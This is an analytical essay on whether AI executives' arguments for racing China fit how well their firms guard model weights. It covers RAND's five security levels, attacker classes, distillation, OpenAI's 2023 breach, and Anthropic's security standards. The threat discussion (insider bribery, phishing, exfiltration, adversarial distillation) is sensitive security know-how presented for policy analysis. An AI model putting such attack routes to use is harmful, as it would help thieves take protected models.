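# Do AI executives' arguments about racing China fit the security of their model weights?

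## What the China-race argument claims and how weight theft would undercut it

The China-race argument is the claim that US companies, or democracies more broadly, must build advanced AI first, or stay ahead once they have it, because China would otherwise lead. Two of its most prominent proponents in 2024 and 2025 were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. By 2026 both had come to support slowing down, but the argument persisted. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes opponents of a voluntary slowdown who fear its effect on competition with China.

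Critics of Amodei and Altman answer that a lead over China is worth little if China can steal the trained models. A trained model is a computer file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without training it. If Anthropic and OpenAI cannot keep that file from Chinese intelligence services, some of their work to stay ahead of China may end up helping China. How fair this criticism is depends on what Amodei and Altman wrote, what protections their companies had in place at the time, and which attackers the companies hoped to stop.

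### What a rival could take

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust these numbers from arbitrary starting values until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs far less, under half a cent for roughly 750 words by RAND's estimate. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost but still needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run it at scale. He also needs to know the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which RAND's researchers thought he might infer from the weights. The developer can't monitor or limit how he uses the model.

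Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking the weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Companies do this with their own models to get smaller and cheaper ones. A rival can do it through the same interface that paying customers use. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes the term "adversarial distillation attack" for this to US labs. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks such copying is hard to block without making the product less useful, as he writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. But he also expects distillation to fall short in some cases, where an attacker will still want the weights.

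A rival could also steal algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which are short enough to pass on in conversation. Better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 report. Stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though it can then improve every later model they train. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made any language model of their own much more usable.

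Export controls are US limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Like good security, which keeps China from taking American models, they protect a US lead. They make it harder for China to train its own models and to run the ones it has.

A lead is the number of months a rival needs to match the best US models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best models with published weights about six months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This gap is only a rough stand-in for the US lead over China, because it compares ways of releasing models rather than countries. But it suggests a lead of months rather than decades, which is short by the standards of most technologies.

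### The charge, step by step

The critics' case has four steps:

1. The executives justify building AI quickly by the need for a lead over China.
2. A lead counts only if China cannot take it.
3. The companies' security would not stop China from taking the weights.
4. So speed alone does not serve the goal the executives give for it.

A reader can settle from Amodei's and Altman's writings whether they justified speed this way. Whether their security would stop China is also a factual question, but the companies keep much of the evidence secret.

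The claim that a lead counts only if China cannot take it depends on an empirical question, which is how long a theft would erase the lead. Stolen weights are a copy of one model as it was on the day of the theft. The thief draws level that day, but the gap opens again when the US company trains its next model, unless the thief steals that one too or can use the first to catch up. Theft might therefore erase a lead permanently or only temporarily, depending on what the model can do and how many chips the thief has to run it.

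The critics take as given the value judgement that a Chinese lead would be bad enough to justify haste. Anyone who doubts that can reject the China-race argument without bringing up weight theft. How much delay a company should accept for better protection is also a value judgement, as is whether a lead that might leak is still better than none. The critics' conclusion is that if companies want the lead, they have to guard it. It doesn't follow that they should slow down, since racing with strong security would fully answer the criticism.

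### Aschenbrenner's statement of it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this charge in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wants the US to win the race, but he complains that the leading labs describe their technology as decisive for national security while protecting it about as well as an ordinary startup protects its software. He writes that none of the planned investment matters if China can "simply steal the model weights" or the key algorithmic secrets.

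He thinks stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it "doesn't do that much" for the Chinese Communist Party. He worries instead about the theft of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he roughly means systems that can do the work of capable people, including AI researchers. He thought AGI was a real possibility within three or four years. In his worst case, China steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just as such systems begin to speed up AI research. Even if China had been far behind until then, it could use copies of the stolen system to build its successors. This is his answer to the objection that stolen weights are only a snapshot and become outdated.

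Aschenbrenner thought the weak security of 2024 mattered because it would take so long to fix. He expected that protecting weights from states would require new hardware and a different data centre design, tested and revised over several rounds, and that this would "probably" take many years. A company that waited until it had AGI would have to either press ahead and let China take the result, or stop to build its defences and risk losing its lead. With AGI perhaps three years off, he concluded, the work had to start at once. By his standard, Amodei and Altman should be judged for 2024 and 2025 more on whether their companies were building the security that later models would need than on whether China could have stolen the current model.

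He allowed no such grace period for algorithmic secrets, because the labs were already developing the important ones. He guessed that these secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power to whoever held them, whereas export controls had perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs. Without better security, he predicted, the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That forecast is hard to check, since a successful theft may never become known. Brundage's priorities are nearly the opposite. He suspects that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Weights fill terabytes, hardly anyone needs direct access to them, and engineers can restrict how fast data leaves a building. Both men could be right, in which case weights are easier to protect but algorithmic secrets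 mattered more in 2024.

One of the two objections Aschenbrenner addresses is that strict security would slow American research. He agrees that it would, and calls the problem a tragedy of the commons because a measure that slows a lab by 10% hurts it against its American competitors, but the country is better off keeping 90% of its progress than having all of it stolen. Total theft is an extreme assumption, but his argument doesn't need it. By the same simple arithmetic, a 10% slowdown that stopped all theft would benefit the country if China would otherwise have stolen more than a tenth of the progress. The weaker assumption is that a 10% slowdown would be enough to stop all theft.

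The other objection is that the US could stay ahead despite leaks by moving faster. He replies that China may be able to build more data centres. He also argues that a lead of one or two months is much worse than a lead of one or two years, because it would mean a headlong race with less time to make very powerful systems safe.

His evidence about the labs is uneven. Some of it is hearsay from friends and San Francisco parties. His stronger evidence includes the indictment of a Google employee who, prosecutors said, pasted source code into Apple's Notes app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them without setting off an alarm. He also cites Google DeepMind, which he thinks is probably the best-defended lab and which, by his reading, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. Judging how far the labs' security falls short requires a common scale and a description of the attackers.

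### RAND's attackers and its five levels

RAND had published both a few days earlier, at the end of May 2024. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others are typical of intelligence services, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an agent hired, reading the signals that equipment leaks, or tampering with a supplier's products. The list also includes distillation and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere.

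Each method could give an attacker a separate way in, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a forgotten copy on a less secure server. RAND also found eight methods that are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. The class definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, give the approximate size of a single operation:

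| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Rough size of one operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access |
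| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The operations SL5 is meant to stop involve ten times the people and a hundred times the money of those SL4 is meant to stop, so the phrase "would not stop China" is ambiguous. RAND's researchers estimate that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but reserve SL5-type operations for the handful of targets they care about most. A company at SL3 should expect a fairly routine state operation to succeed. A company at SL4 would probably withstand most of those and lose its weights only if Beijing made them a leading national priority. Beijing might not do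 that for a chatbot, but it presumably would for the automated researcher that Aschenbrenner describes.

RAND's 2024 report describes SL5, the highest security level, as "currently not possible", and its summary says the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy. A later essay for the think tank IFP, by researchers behind the report, proposed a national sprint towards SL5. RAND's summary also lists more urgent steps, which may matter more for judging the companies. These include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and setting up programmes to catch insiders. RAND judged that most of these steps were feasible within about a year and that the leading companies had not yet carried them out comprehensively.

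A security level describes resistance to a class of attacker. For each level, RAND gives a benchmark, a list of measures that experts considered the minimum, but warns that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could implement every SL3 measure and still be breached by a criminal gang through a gap that the list doesn't cover. The experts also disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even SL5 is defined cautiously, as a system that one could "plausibly" claim thwarts most such operations.

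Ratings of SL2 or SL3 are therefore opinions, usually from outsiders, but they broadly agree. Jeffrey Ladish, in a 2024 talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most labs at level 2 or 3. Lisa Thiergart, in a later talk, *Security*, said that the leading labs were not safe from states that made them a priority target. The blog AI Lab Watch reviewed the companies' published safety policies and found plans for only SL3 or SL4 for powerful future models. The one exception was Anthropic's stated aim of eventually stopping state-level thieves, which the blog's author did not find credible. None of them had a company's internal records. But RAND's researchers had talked to the companies' security staff, and the leading companies did not claim to be at SL5. The factual step about security therefore looks solid for a top-priority operation by China. For routine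 Chinese operations it is probably true but less certain, and it could differ between companies and from year to year.

### Contradiction, failure of means, and disbelief

People who press this charge against Amodei and Altman often run together three different accusations, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that executives' statements contradict each other, which depends only on what they have said. It would be true if, for example, an executive told Congress that the company's models were safe from Chinese intelligence but told its auditors that it did not defend against states. An executive who says that the US must stay ahead and that the company's security has gaps is not contradicting himself, because both can be true and someone worried about the situation would say both.

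The next accusation is that an executive did not take the steps his own goal required. To support it, a critic has to show that guarding the weights was necessary for the lead the executive wanted, that he could have done more to guard them, and that he did not. RAND's timelines matter for judging whether he could have done more. Nobody could build SL5 in 2024, so no company can be blamed for lacking it then, but a critic can fairly ask why a company had not finished the measures on RAND's one-year list or begun the work that takes five years. An executive who thinks theft is possible but far from certain can reasonably race before his defences are complete, as long as he is actually building them.

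The most serious accusation is that an executive's conduct shows he doesn't believe his own argument and is using China as an excuse to build what he wanted to build anyway. Aschenbrenner comes close to saying this when he describes "mental dissonance" at the labs, where people would agree, with a smirk, that they would all end up working in a bunker. But he explains the conduct by saying that commercial interests win whenever a hard choice comes up, which could be true even if the executives sincerely believe the argument.

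Showing that an executive doesn't believe the China-race argument takes much more evidence than showing that he has failed to act on it, because weak security has many other possible causes. The most obvious is competition. Brundage notes that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so a firm couldn't sustain a measure that halved its pace of research or drove its researchers to a rival unless others adopted it too. AI Lab Watch, which is much harsher on the companies, gives the same reason for their lack of SL5 plans. An executive might also think today's models aren't worth a state's effort to steal, have defences he doesn't disclose, or have put off dealing with a problem whose consequences come later.

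Weak security by itself is little evidence that an executive is insincere, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an insincere executive would run a company with weak security 95% of the time, and a sincere one under the same competitive pressure would do so 80% of the time. A critic who started with a 25% suspicion of insincerity should then raise it to about 28% after seeing weak security. Weak security could still be nearly decisive evidence that the conduct fails the goal, since that doesn't depend on what anyone privately thinks.

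To make a stronger case, a critic needs evidence of behavior that would be unlikely from an executive who sincerely believed the China-race argument. Neglecting cheap security measures would be stronger evidence than neglecting expensive ones. Opposing security rules that bound every company equally would also be strong evidence, because such rules remove the excuse that competitors would gain an advantage. AI Lab Watch suggests that companies could state what security they would think appropriate if they had no competitors, admit where they fall short of it, and call loudly for everyone to improve together. Doing so would be evidence of sincerity. It would require little, and an executive who believed the argument and felt trapped by competition would have every reason to do it.

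## Altman's July 2024 op-ed and OpenAI's security that year

On 25 July 2024 Altman set out the China-race argument in a Washington Post op-ed. He listed four things the US had to get right in AI and put security first, so critics can't fairly accuse him of overlooking theft, though they can still ask what OpenAI was doing to prevent it that year.

### What Altman argued for

Altman wrote in *Who will control the future of AI?* that either the US and its allies would lead in AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian states or movements would use AI to "cement and expand their power". He saw "no third option". He thought the US was ahead but that its lead was "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it.

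He supports this with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever comes first in AI will rule the world and China's declared aim of leading in AI by 2030. These statements of ambition don't show how close Russia or China was to leading. He predicts that if such governments took the lead, they would find new ways to spy on their citizens, build new cyberweapons and force American companies to share user data. He doesn't explain how a Chinese lead would let Beijing force American companies to do that.

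To keep the lead, he wants a US-led coalition of like-minded countries and progress on four things:

1. Security measures to protect AI companies' intellectual property.
2. Infrastructure, mainly data centres and power plants, and investment in skilled people.
3. A policy on "commercial diplomacy", covering export controls, foreign investment and which chips, data and code can go into data centres abroad.
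4. International norms for AI, which he says will require the US to keep talking to China.

Altman asks for clarity on export controls but takes no position on whether to tighten them. He also wants developers in partner countries to have ready access to open-source models. People in China can download those models too, so releasing them fits his goal only if they are well behind the private ones.

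In his op-ed, Altman calls mainly for construction. He gives one paragraph to security and three to infrastructure and talent. He doesn't ask companies to train models faster or cut back on safety work, and he uses the phrase "as quickly as possible" only once, about developing security measures. The day before the op-ed appeared, he said in an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* that the democratic world needed "to win here" and complained that Washington wasn't serious enough. He wanted state governments to do more about data centres, power, water and manufacturing. That May, in Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he had named energy and data centre construction as the hard problems, now that chip production was improving. In November, OpenAI (2024) repeated his line that "infrastructure is destiny" in a blueprint calling for investment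 to extend the US lead.

Altman uses the rivalry with China to justify building a great deal of computing power, which would also speed up AI development. The op-ed therefore supports a weaker form of the first step in the critics' case.

### What he wrote about stealing weights

Altman writes that American AI companies "need to craft robust security measures" so that the coalition keeps its lead in current and future models. These measures would include new defences for networks and data centres to "prevent hackers from stealing key intellectual property such as model weights". He suggests that the government and the companies develop the measures together, and he expects AI to help human analysts spot attacks.

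Altman is describing protections that the industry still had to build, and he doesn't discuss OpenAI's own security. He also doesn't say whether the "hackers" are criminals or intelligence services, though on RAND's scale the defences a company needs depend on which they are.

Altman concedes much of the critics' case in this passage. He presents security as a condition of keeping the lead, which is the second step in their argument. By asking for new defences, he also implies that the existing ones were not good enough, which is close to their third. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for AI safety laws, agreed with him about cybersecurity in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* but objected that his proposals as a whole did not go far enough.

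Altman also knew that states were interested in OpenAI. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him in March 2024 how hard state actors were trying to infiltrate the company, he answered "They're trying" and declined to give details, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Fortune (2024) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen called American labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" that same month. Andreessen was quarrelling publicly with an early OpenAI investor at the time, so his remark is weak evidence about the company's defences.

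### The 2023 intrusion

Three weeks before the op-ed, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. According to the syndicated version, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The newspaper relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

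Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023, and *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) adds that they also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement either. They saw no threat to national security, because they took the hacker for a private person and knew of nothing linking him to another country's government. OpenAI did not dispute the breach, and a spokesperson told Jackson that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

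The executives' reason for not calling the FBI is weak. A private hacker can sell what he takes, and the FBI is better placed than a software company to find out whom he works for. Even if they were right that he was acting alone, the breach reflects badly on the forum's security, because a lone outsider probably belongs in one of RAND's two lowest classes of attacker.

The theft involved algorithmic insights, which Aschenbrenner thought mattered most in those years, rather than weights. Such insights are partly recorded in documents and staff communications, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, so an internal forum is a natural place to look for them. How much this hacker learned is unknown. After the breach, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China. OpenAI later fired him and said it was for leaking, while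 he said the reasons were political. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal and rejected his description of its security.

### What OpenAI published about its defences

OpenAI published two long posts on protecting its models before the op-ed appeared. In the first, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024), the company wrote that "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" were pursuing AI and that it defended against them every day. That phrase seems to describe states, though OpenAI did not name any.

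The post explains why weights are harder to protect than many other valuable files. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep it offline. Weights have to be on connected machines so that customers can use the model, and on research machines so that staff can develop the next one. A computer also has to decrypt them before it can run the model. OpenAI proposed six kinds of protection, of which three bear most directly on theft:

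- **Encryption tied to the chip.** The weights would stay encrypted until they reached an AI chip, and only authorised chips could decrypt them.
- **Isolation.** Sensitive systems could work without an internet connection, and the cloud provider's own engineers could not reach the weights.
- **Stricter data centres.** Staff would work under two-person rules and could not carry storage devices in or out. A remote switch might cut off or wipe a site that someone had broken into.

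The other proposals were AI-specific audits, the use of AI in defence, and backup layers of protection with continuing research into their flaws. OpenAI wrote that doing all this at the scale it needed would take "research, investment, and commitment", and that success with the encryption technology was "far from given". Altman's July op-ed used forward-looking language, as his security staff had in what they published in May.

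The second post, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024), describes controls the company was already using. More than one person had to approve access to storage that held sensitive weights, and the permission expired after a set time. The research network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations, which makes it harder to copy a very large file to an outside server. An outside security firm had tested the research environment by trying to break in. OpenAI kept its detection methods secret. It allowed exceptions to its rules when research required them, and used other controls to compensate.

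These controls offer real protection, since under the approval rule, for instance, a bribed researcher could not give himself access to the weights on his own. But OpenAI didn't specify in the post which attackers the controls were meant to stop, and it was still working out which security standard to apply to its research systems. Those systems also ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so OpenAI's security depended partly on Microsoft's. In June 2024 Microsoft's president testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used his company's systems to attack federal networks. His testimony makes the isolation proposals in the May post look urgent, though it doesn't show that the same hackers could have reached OpenAI's weights.

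OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published that October, describes an attempted hack by a suspected China-based group. The group posed as ChatGPT users asking for help and emailed OpenAI employees a malicious attachment. Opening it would have installed software that let the group take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI learned of the campaign in May 2024 from another organisation's security team, and found that its filters had kept the emails out of employees' corporate inboxes. This counts in the company's favour, although blocking a phishing email is far easier than withstanding the state operations that SL4 is meant to withstand.

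Saunders (2024), a former employee, gave the most damaging testimony. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, he told a Senate subcommittee in September that security at OpenAI "was not prioritized", and that during "long periods of time" he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had worked there for three years and was describing what he himself could have done, which makes him a better source than Andreessen. But he gave no dates, so OpenAI may have closed these gaps before it described its controls in June, in which case the controls were recent.

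### What the reply answers and what it leaves

Altman's defenders can reply that he raised the security problem in his op-ed and listed it before his other proposals, which refutes the charge that he contradicted himself.

The reply helps him less against the suspicion that he didn't believe his own argument. Altman called for better security across the industry, as an executive who was sincere about China would, but one who mainly wanted permits and power plants could have written the same paragraph, because it required nothing of OpenAI and admitted no particular weakness. A frank account of where the company fell short would have been more convincing. He had an occasion to give one, because three days before the op-ed appeared, five senators had written to ask him what OpenAI was doing to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its models (U.S. Senate, 2024). A news report on the company's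 31 July answer described promises about safety research and staff agreements but nothing about theft (NDTV, 2024). News summaries leave things out, so this is only a small point against him.

Because Altman raised the security problem himself, it is harder to defend him against the charge that his conduct didn't serve his goal. He can't say he didn't know the US lead depended on security, so the defence has to be that OpenAI was doing what it reasonably could.

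A fair standard for July 2024 can't include SL5. Even in 2026 the drafters of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* were aiming for 2028 or 2029. It can't include everything on RAND's one-year list either, since RAND had published that list only two months earlier. But the ideas weren't new to the companies. RAND had issued an interim version in 2023 and had interviewed senior security staff at leading AI companies. By July 2024 OpenAI should have had the simpler measures well under way and have started on the ones that take years. The public record for that year is mixed:

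| What the goal required | What OpenAI disclosed in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Few people with access to the weights | Approval by several people and expiring permissions, but no figure for how many had access |
| Few copies, on monitored systems | Private storage and secret detection methods, but no figure for the number of copies |
| Tests by outsiders posing as attackers | A break-in test by an outside firm and further exercises, with no results published |
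| Limits on which staff can see secret methods | Still "pursuing" broader limits in September |
| New hardware and data centre designs | Six areas of work named in May, with no budget or timetable |

The September entry comes from OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), in which the company also wrote that it was seeking more staff for round-the-clock security monitoring. OpenAI had known since early 2023 that an outsider could read its researchers' discussions. Eighteen months later it was still expanding the internal divisions that limit how much one intruder, or one disloyal employee, can learn. Competition may explain the delay, because such divisions slow research by keeping people from building on work they aren't allowed to see. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't call the FBI, which would have done the company little harm beyond some embarrassment.

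OpenAI was also acting on the problem. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, notes that the company had announced weeks earlier that Paul Nakasone would join the board's new safety and security committee. Nakasone is a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, so he knew what state hackers can do. The company's general assurances are less useful, because outsiders can't tell from them how much its security improved over time. OpenAI told the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 that it was investing in safeguards against hackers and insiders to protect unreleased weights, and OpenAI (2025) said almost the same in an update for the Paris summit fifteen months later.

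The op-ed fits the goal worst on long-term work. Altman was asking the country to build "significantly larger quantities" of data centres and power plants. The SL5 standard warns that companies have to plan some protections years ahead, when constructing the building and choosing hardware. A company that builds its data centres before working out how to defend them may have to rebuild them or run its most valuable models in places that a state can break into. Altman's first two requests were for security and construction, but he did not make one a condition of the other. He could have proposed that any data centre built with government help meet a security standard designed to resist states, which would have bound his competitors too.

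## Amodei's essays of October 2024 to January 2025 and the reply that chips matter more than weights

Amodei made the China-race argument in three pieces published between October 2024 and January 2025. He relied much more on export controls than Altman had, so he can reply to the critics, as Altman could not, that a stolen model may do China little good if China lacks the chips.

### From a coalition of democracies to chip controls

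Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, poor countries and government. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

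He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when such a system appeared, and his best guess at how to achieve this was an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by "securing its supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access" to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals would rather join than compete. He hoped the coalition could then make its lead last.

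In October, Amodei called for "scaling quickly," so he used the rivalry with authoritarian states to justify building AI fast. He did not mention theft of weights in this passage. The phrase "securing its supply chain" more naturally suggests chip factories, though it could cover the labs, and Amodei later said he had meant to include them.

Amodei's next piece, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025 and addressed the incoming administration. His co-author, Matt Pottinger, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two men expected AI to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most scientific fields by 2027. They argued that whoever advanced most over the next four years would be much stronger for decades, because gains in AI build on one another.

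Most of their proposals concerned chips. They wanted Washington to keep its export controls, track the chips it allowed to be exported, and stop Chinese shell companies from training models in data centres abroad. They answered the fear that other countries would simply buy Chinese chips by arguing that Huawei's were substantially worse and that China probably had none to spare. They also welcomed Trump's plans to build data centres faster by improving the energy supply and cutting regulation, but gave this far less space.

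Amodei and Pottinger didn't mention theft of weights either. They came closest when they discussed countries that China might use to get around the controls. They wanted data centres there to receive American chips only if the centres met "verifiable security standards" and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the largest data centres to stay in the US or with its closest partners. Both measures might make theft harder, but Amodei and Pottinger mainly wanted to keep chips and computing time from China. Altman's op-ed was better on one point, because they proposed no security standard for American AI companies, which held the weights most worth stealing.

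Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success did not undermine the case for the controls. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, but said that companies spend the savings on better models, so the best ones keep getting more expensive. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

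Amodei wrote that American companies would certainly have those chips, so the outcome depended on whether China would too. If it did, there would be a "bipolar world", in which China might put more talent and money into military uses and pull ahead. If it did not, only the US and its allies would have such models, at least for a time, and they might use them to build better ones and keep their lead. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

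DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and Amodei thought it very likely that smugglers had supplied some of them. He did not count this as a failure of the controls, arguing that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

The essay does not discuss theft of weights, and in a footnote Amodei declines to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on American models' outputs. Leaving out theft weakens his argument, because he assumes that a country unable to train such a model will not have one. A contributor to a LessWrong page, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China and several other countries would by default be able to steal the first such models almost immediately. The contributor then offered a charitable reading of Amodei, in which the thieves would probably lack the computing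 power to compete.

### His answers on espionage

A week later Amodei discussed theft because Schneider (2025) raised it in a *ChinaTalk* interview. Schneider reminded him of an earlier remark that a state would succeed in stealing weights if it made that its top priority. Amodei replied that the US could not get more than about two years ahead and should aim for two. He said that keeping states from stealing the most powerful models for that long would be "quite challenging" but possible. The companies would need help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves, which would get better at defending networks. Schneider doubted that the government would be much help, since it had failed to protect its own commerce secretary's emails.

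Amodei also argued that a lead would give the US time to make its AI systems safe. Nobody can bind both the US and China the way Congress can bind all American companies with one law. If the two countries were level, neither would dare to slow down, but with a two-year lead the US might spend six months on safety. He thought the US could get ahead by speeding up or by holding China back. Some speeding up would be necessary, but the more the US did, the less time it would have to be careful. Export controls would widen the gap without using up that time.

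So by February 2025 Amodei was recommending chip controls partly as a substitute for speed. Critics who say he simply uses China to justify haste are right about the phrase in his October essay but miss this later argument. He hadn't given up on speed, though, and wrote in the DeepSeek essay that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail".

In the interview, Amodei also accepted that theft could undo the lead. He told Schneider that if a model was very powerful, he did not want China to get it, whether by theft or because someone had released it. He also said that locking down the supply chain had included "lab security". He therefore did not contradict himself, but he made these points in answer to direct questions, after leaving them out of three pieces in which he could have made them to policymakers.

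His silence is a little awkward because export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while better security costs Anthropic money and slows its researchers. A sincere believer in the China-race argument would want both policies. But someone who mainly wanted to help Anthropic would also push for export controls, so his campaign for them is weak evidence of sincerity.

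### The attackers Anthropic was planning for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024, and Anthropic replaced that version on 31 March 2025, so it was in force at the time of both January articles and the interview. It required all of Anthropic's models to meet a set of safeguards called ASL-2. The ASL-2 security standard required a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers".

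In practice this meant keeping copies of the weights only on approved, restricted systems, basing employees' access on their jobs, reviewing suppliers' security and paying outsiders who reported flaws. The wording is close to RAND's definition of SL2, which doesn't cover attacks by criminal syndicates or Chinese intelligence. Amodei told Schneider that ASL-2 was strong but "relatively ordinary" for a technology company.

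The next standard, ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, dealt with theft by attackers other than states. Anthropic expected to need protection against states later, when a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company or dramatically speed up AI progress, but had not yet written down what that protection would involve.

Anthropic set these thresholds by the harm a model could do, such as helping someone with basic scientific training build a biological weapon. It did not count losing a lead over China among those harms, so Beijing could have good reason to steal a model that still counted as ASL-2. During these months Anthropic was not trying to stop China from stealing its models, and Amodei said so publicly, so there is little doubt about the critics' factual claim that its security would not prevent this.

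Amodei can fairly say that nobody needs to guard a mediocre model against the Chinese state, but his own forecasts make the timing of the security work harder to defend. In January 2025 he expected the decisive systems in 2026 or 2027, while RAND estimated that SL5 would take about five years to reach. If both estimates were right, it was already too late to reach SL5 before those systems arrived.

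### Why chips might matter more than the file

Amodei never fully set out the argument that chips matter more than weights, but most of it is in the DeepSeek essay and the interview. Stealing the weights yields one model, whereas a country with enough chips can, as he told Schneider, "make model after model". He thought a thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it substantially harder to develop the next model from it, because the original developer had fitted the stolen one to different machines.

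Stolen weights also lose their value over time. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's December 2024 model came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Stealing the best American model that winter would therefore have gained China less than a year, and that gain would have shrunk each month. Amodei thought the chip controls would last long enough to matter because, although China would probably catch up in chip-making within 10 to 15 years, he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030.

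Chips also limit how many copies of a stolen model can run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI supercomputing at nearly 75%. Even if China had all the rest, it could run only about a third as many copies as the US. This difference would matter if, as Amodei expected, the power of advanced AI comes largely from millions of copies working at once.

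Amodei's own figures also imply that a lab with far fewer chips than the US could still make serious use of stolen weights. If a model takes millions of chips to train and the same chips can run millions of copies, each chip runs very roughly one copy. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips would then run about 50,000 copies, each faster and cleverer than a leading scientist. The US could run far more, but 50,000 would be plenty for a serious AI research programme, and Aschenbrenner's worst case, a stolen model that can do AI research, requires no more than that.

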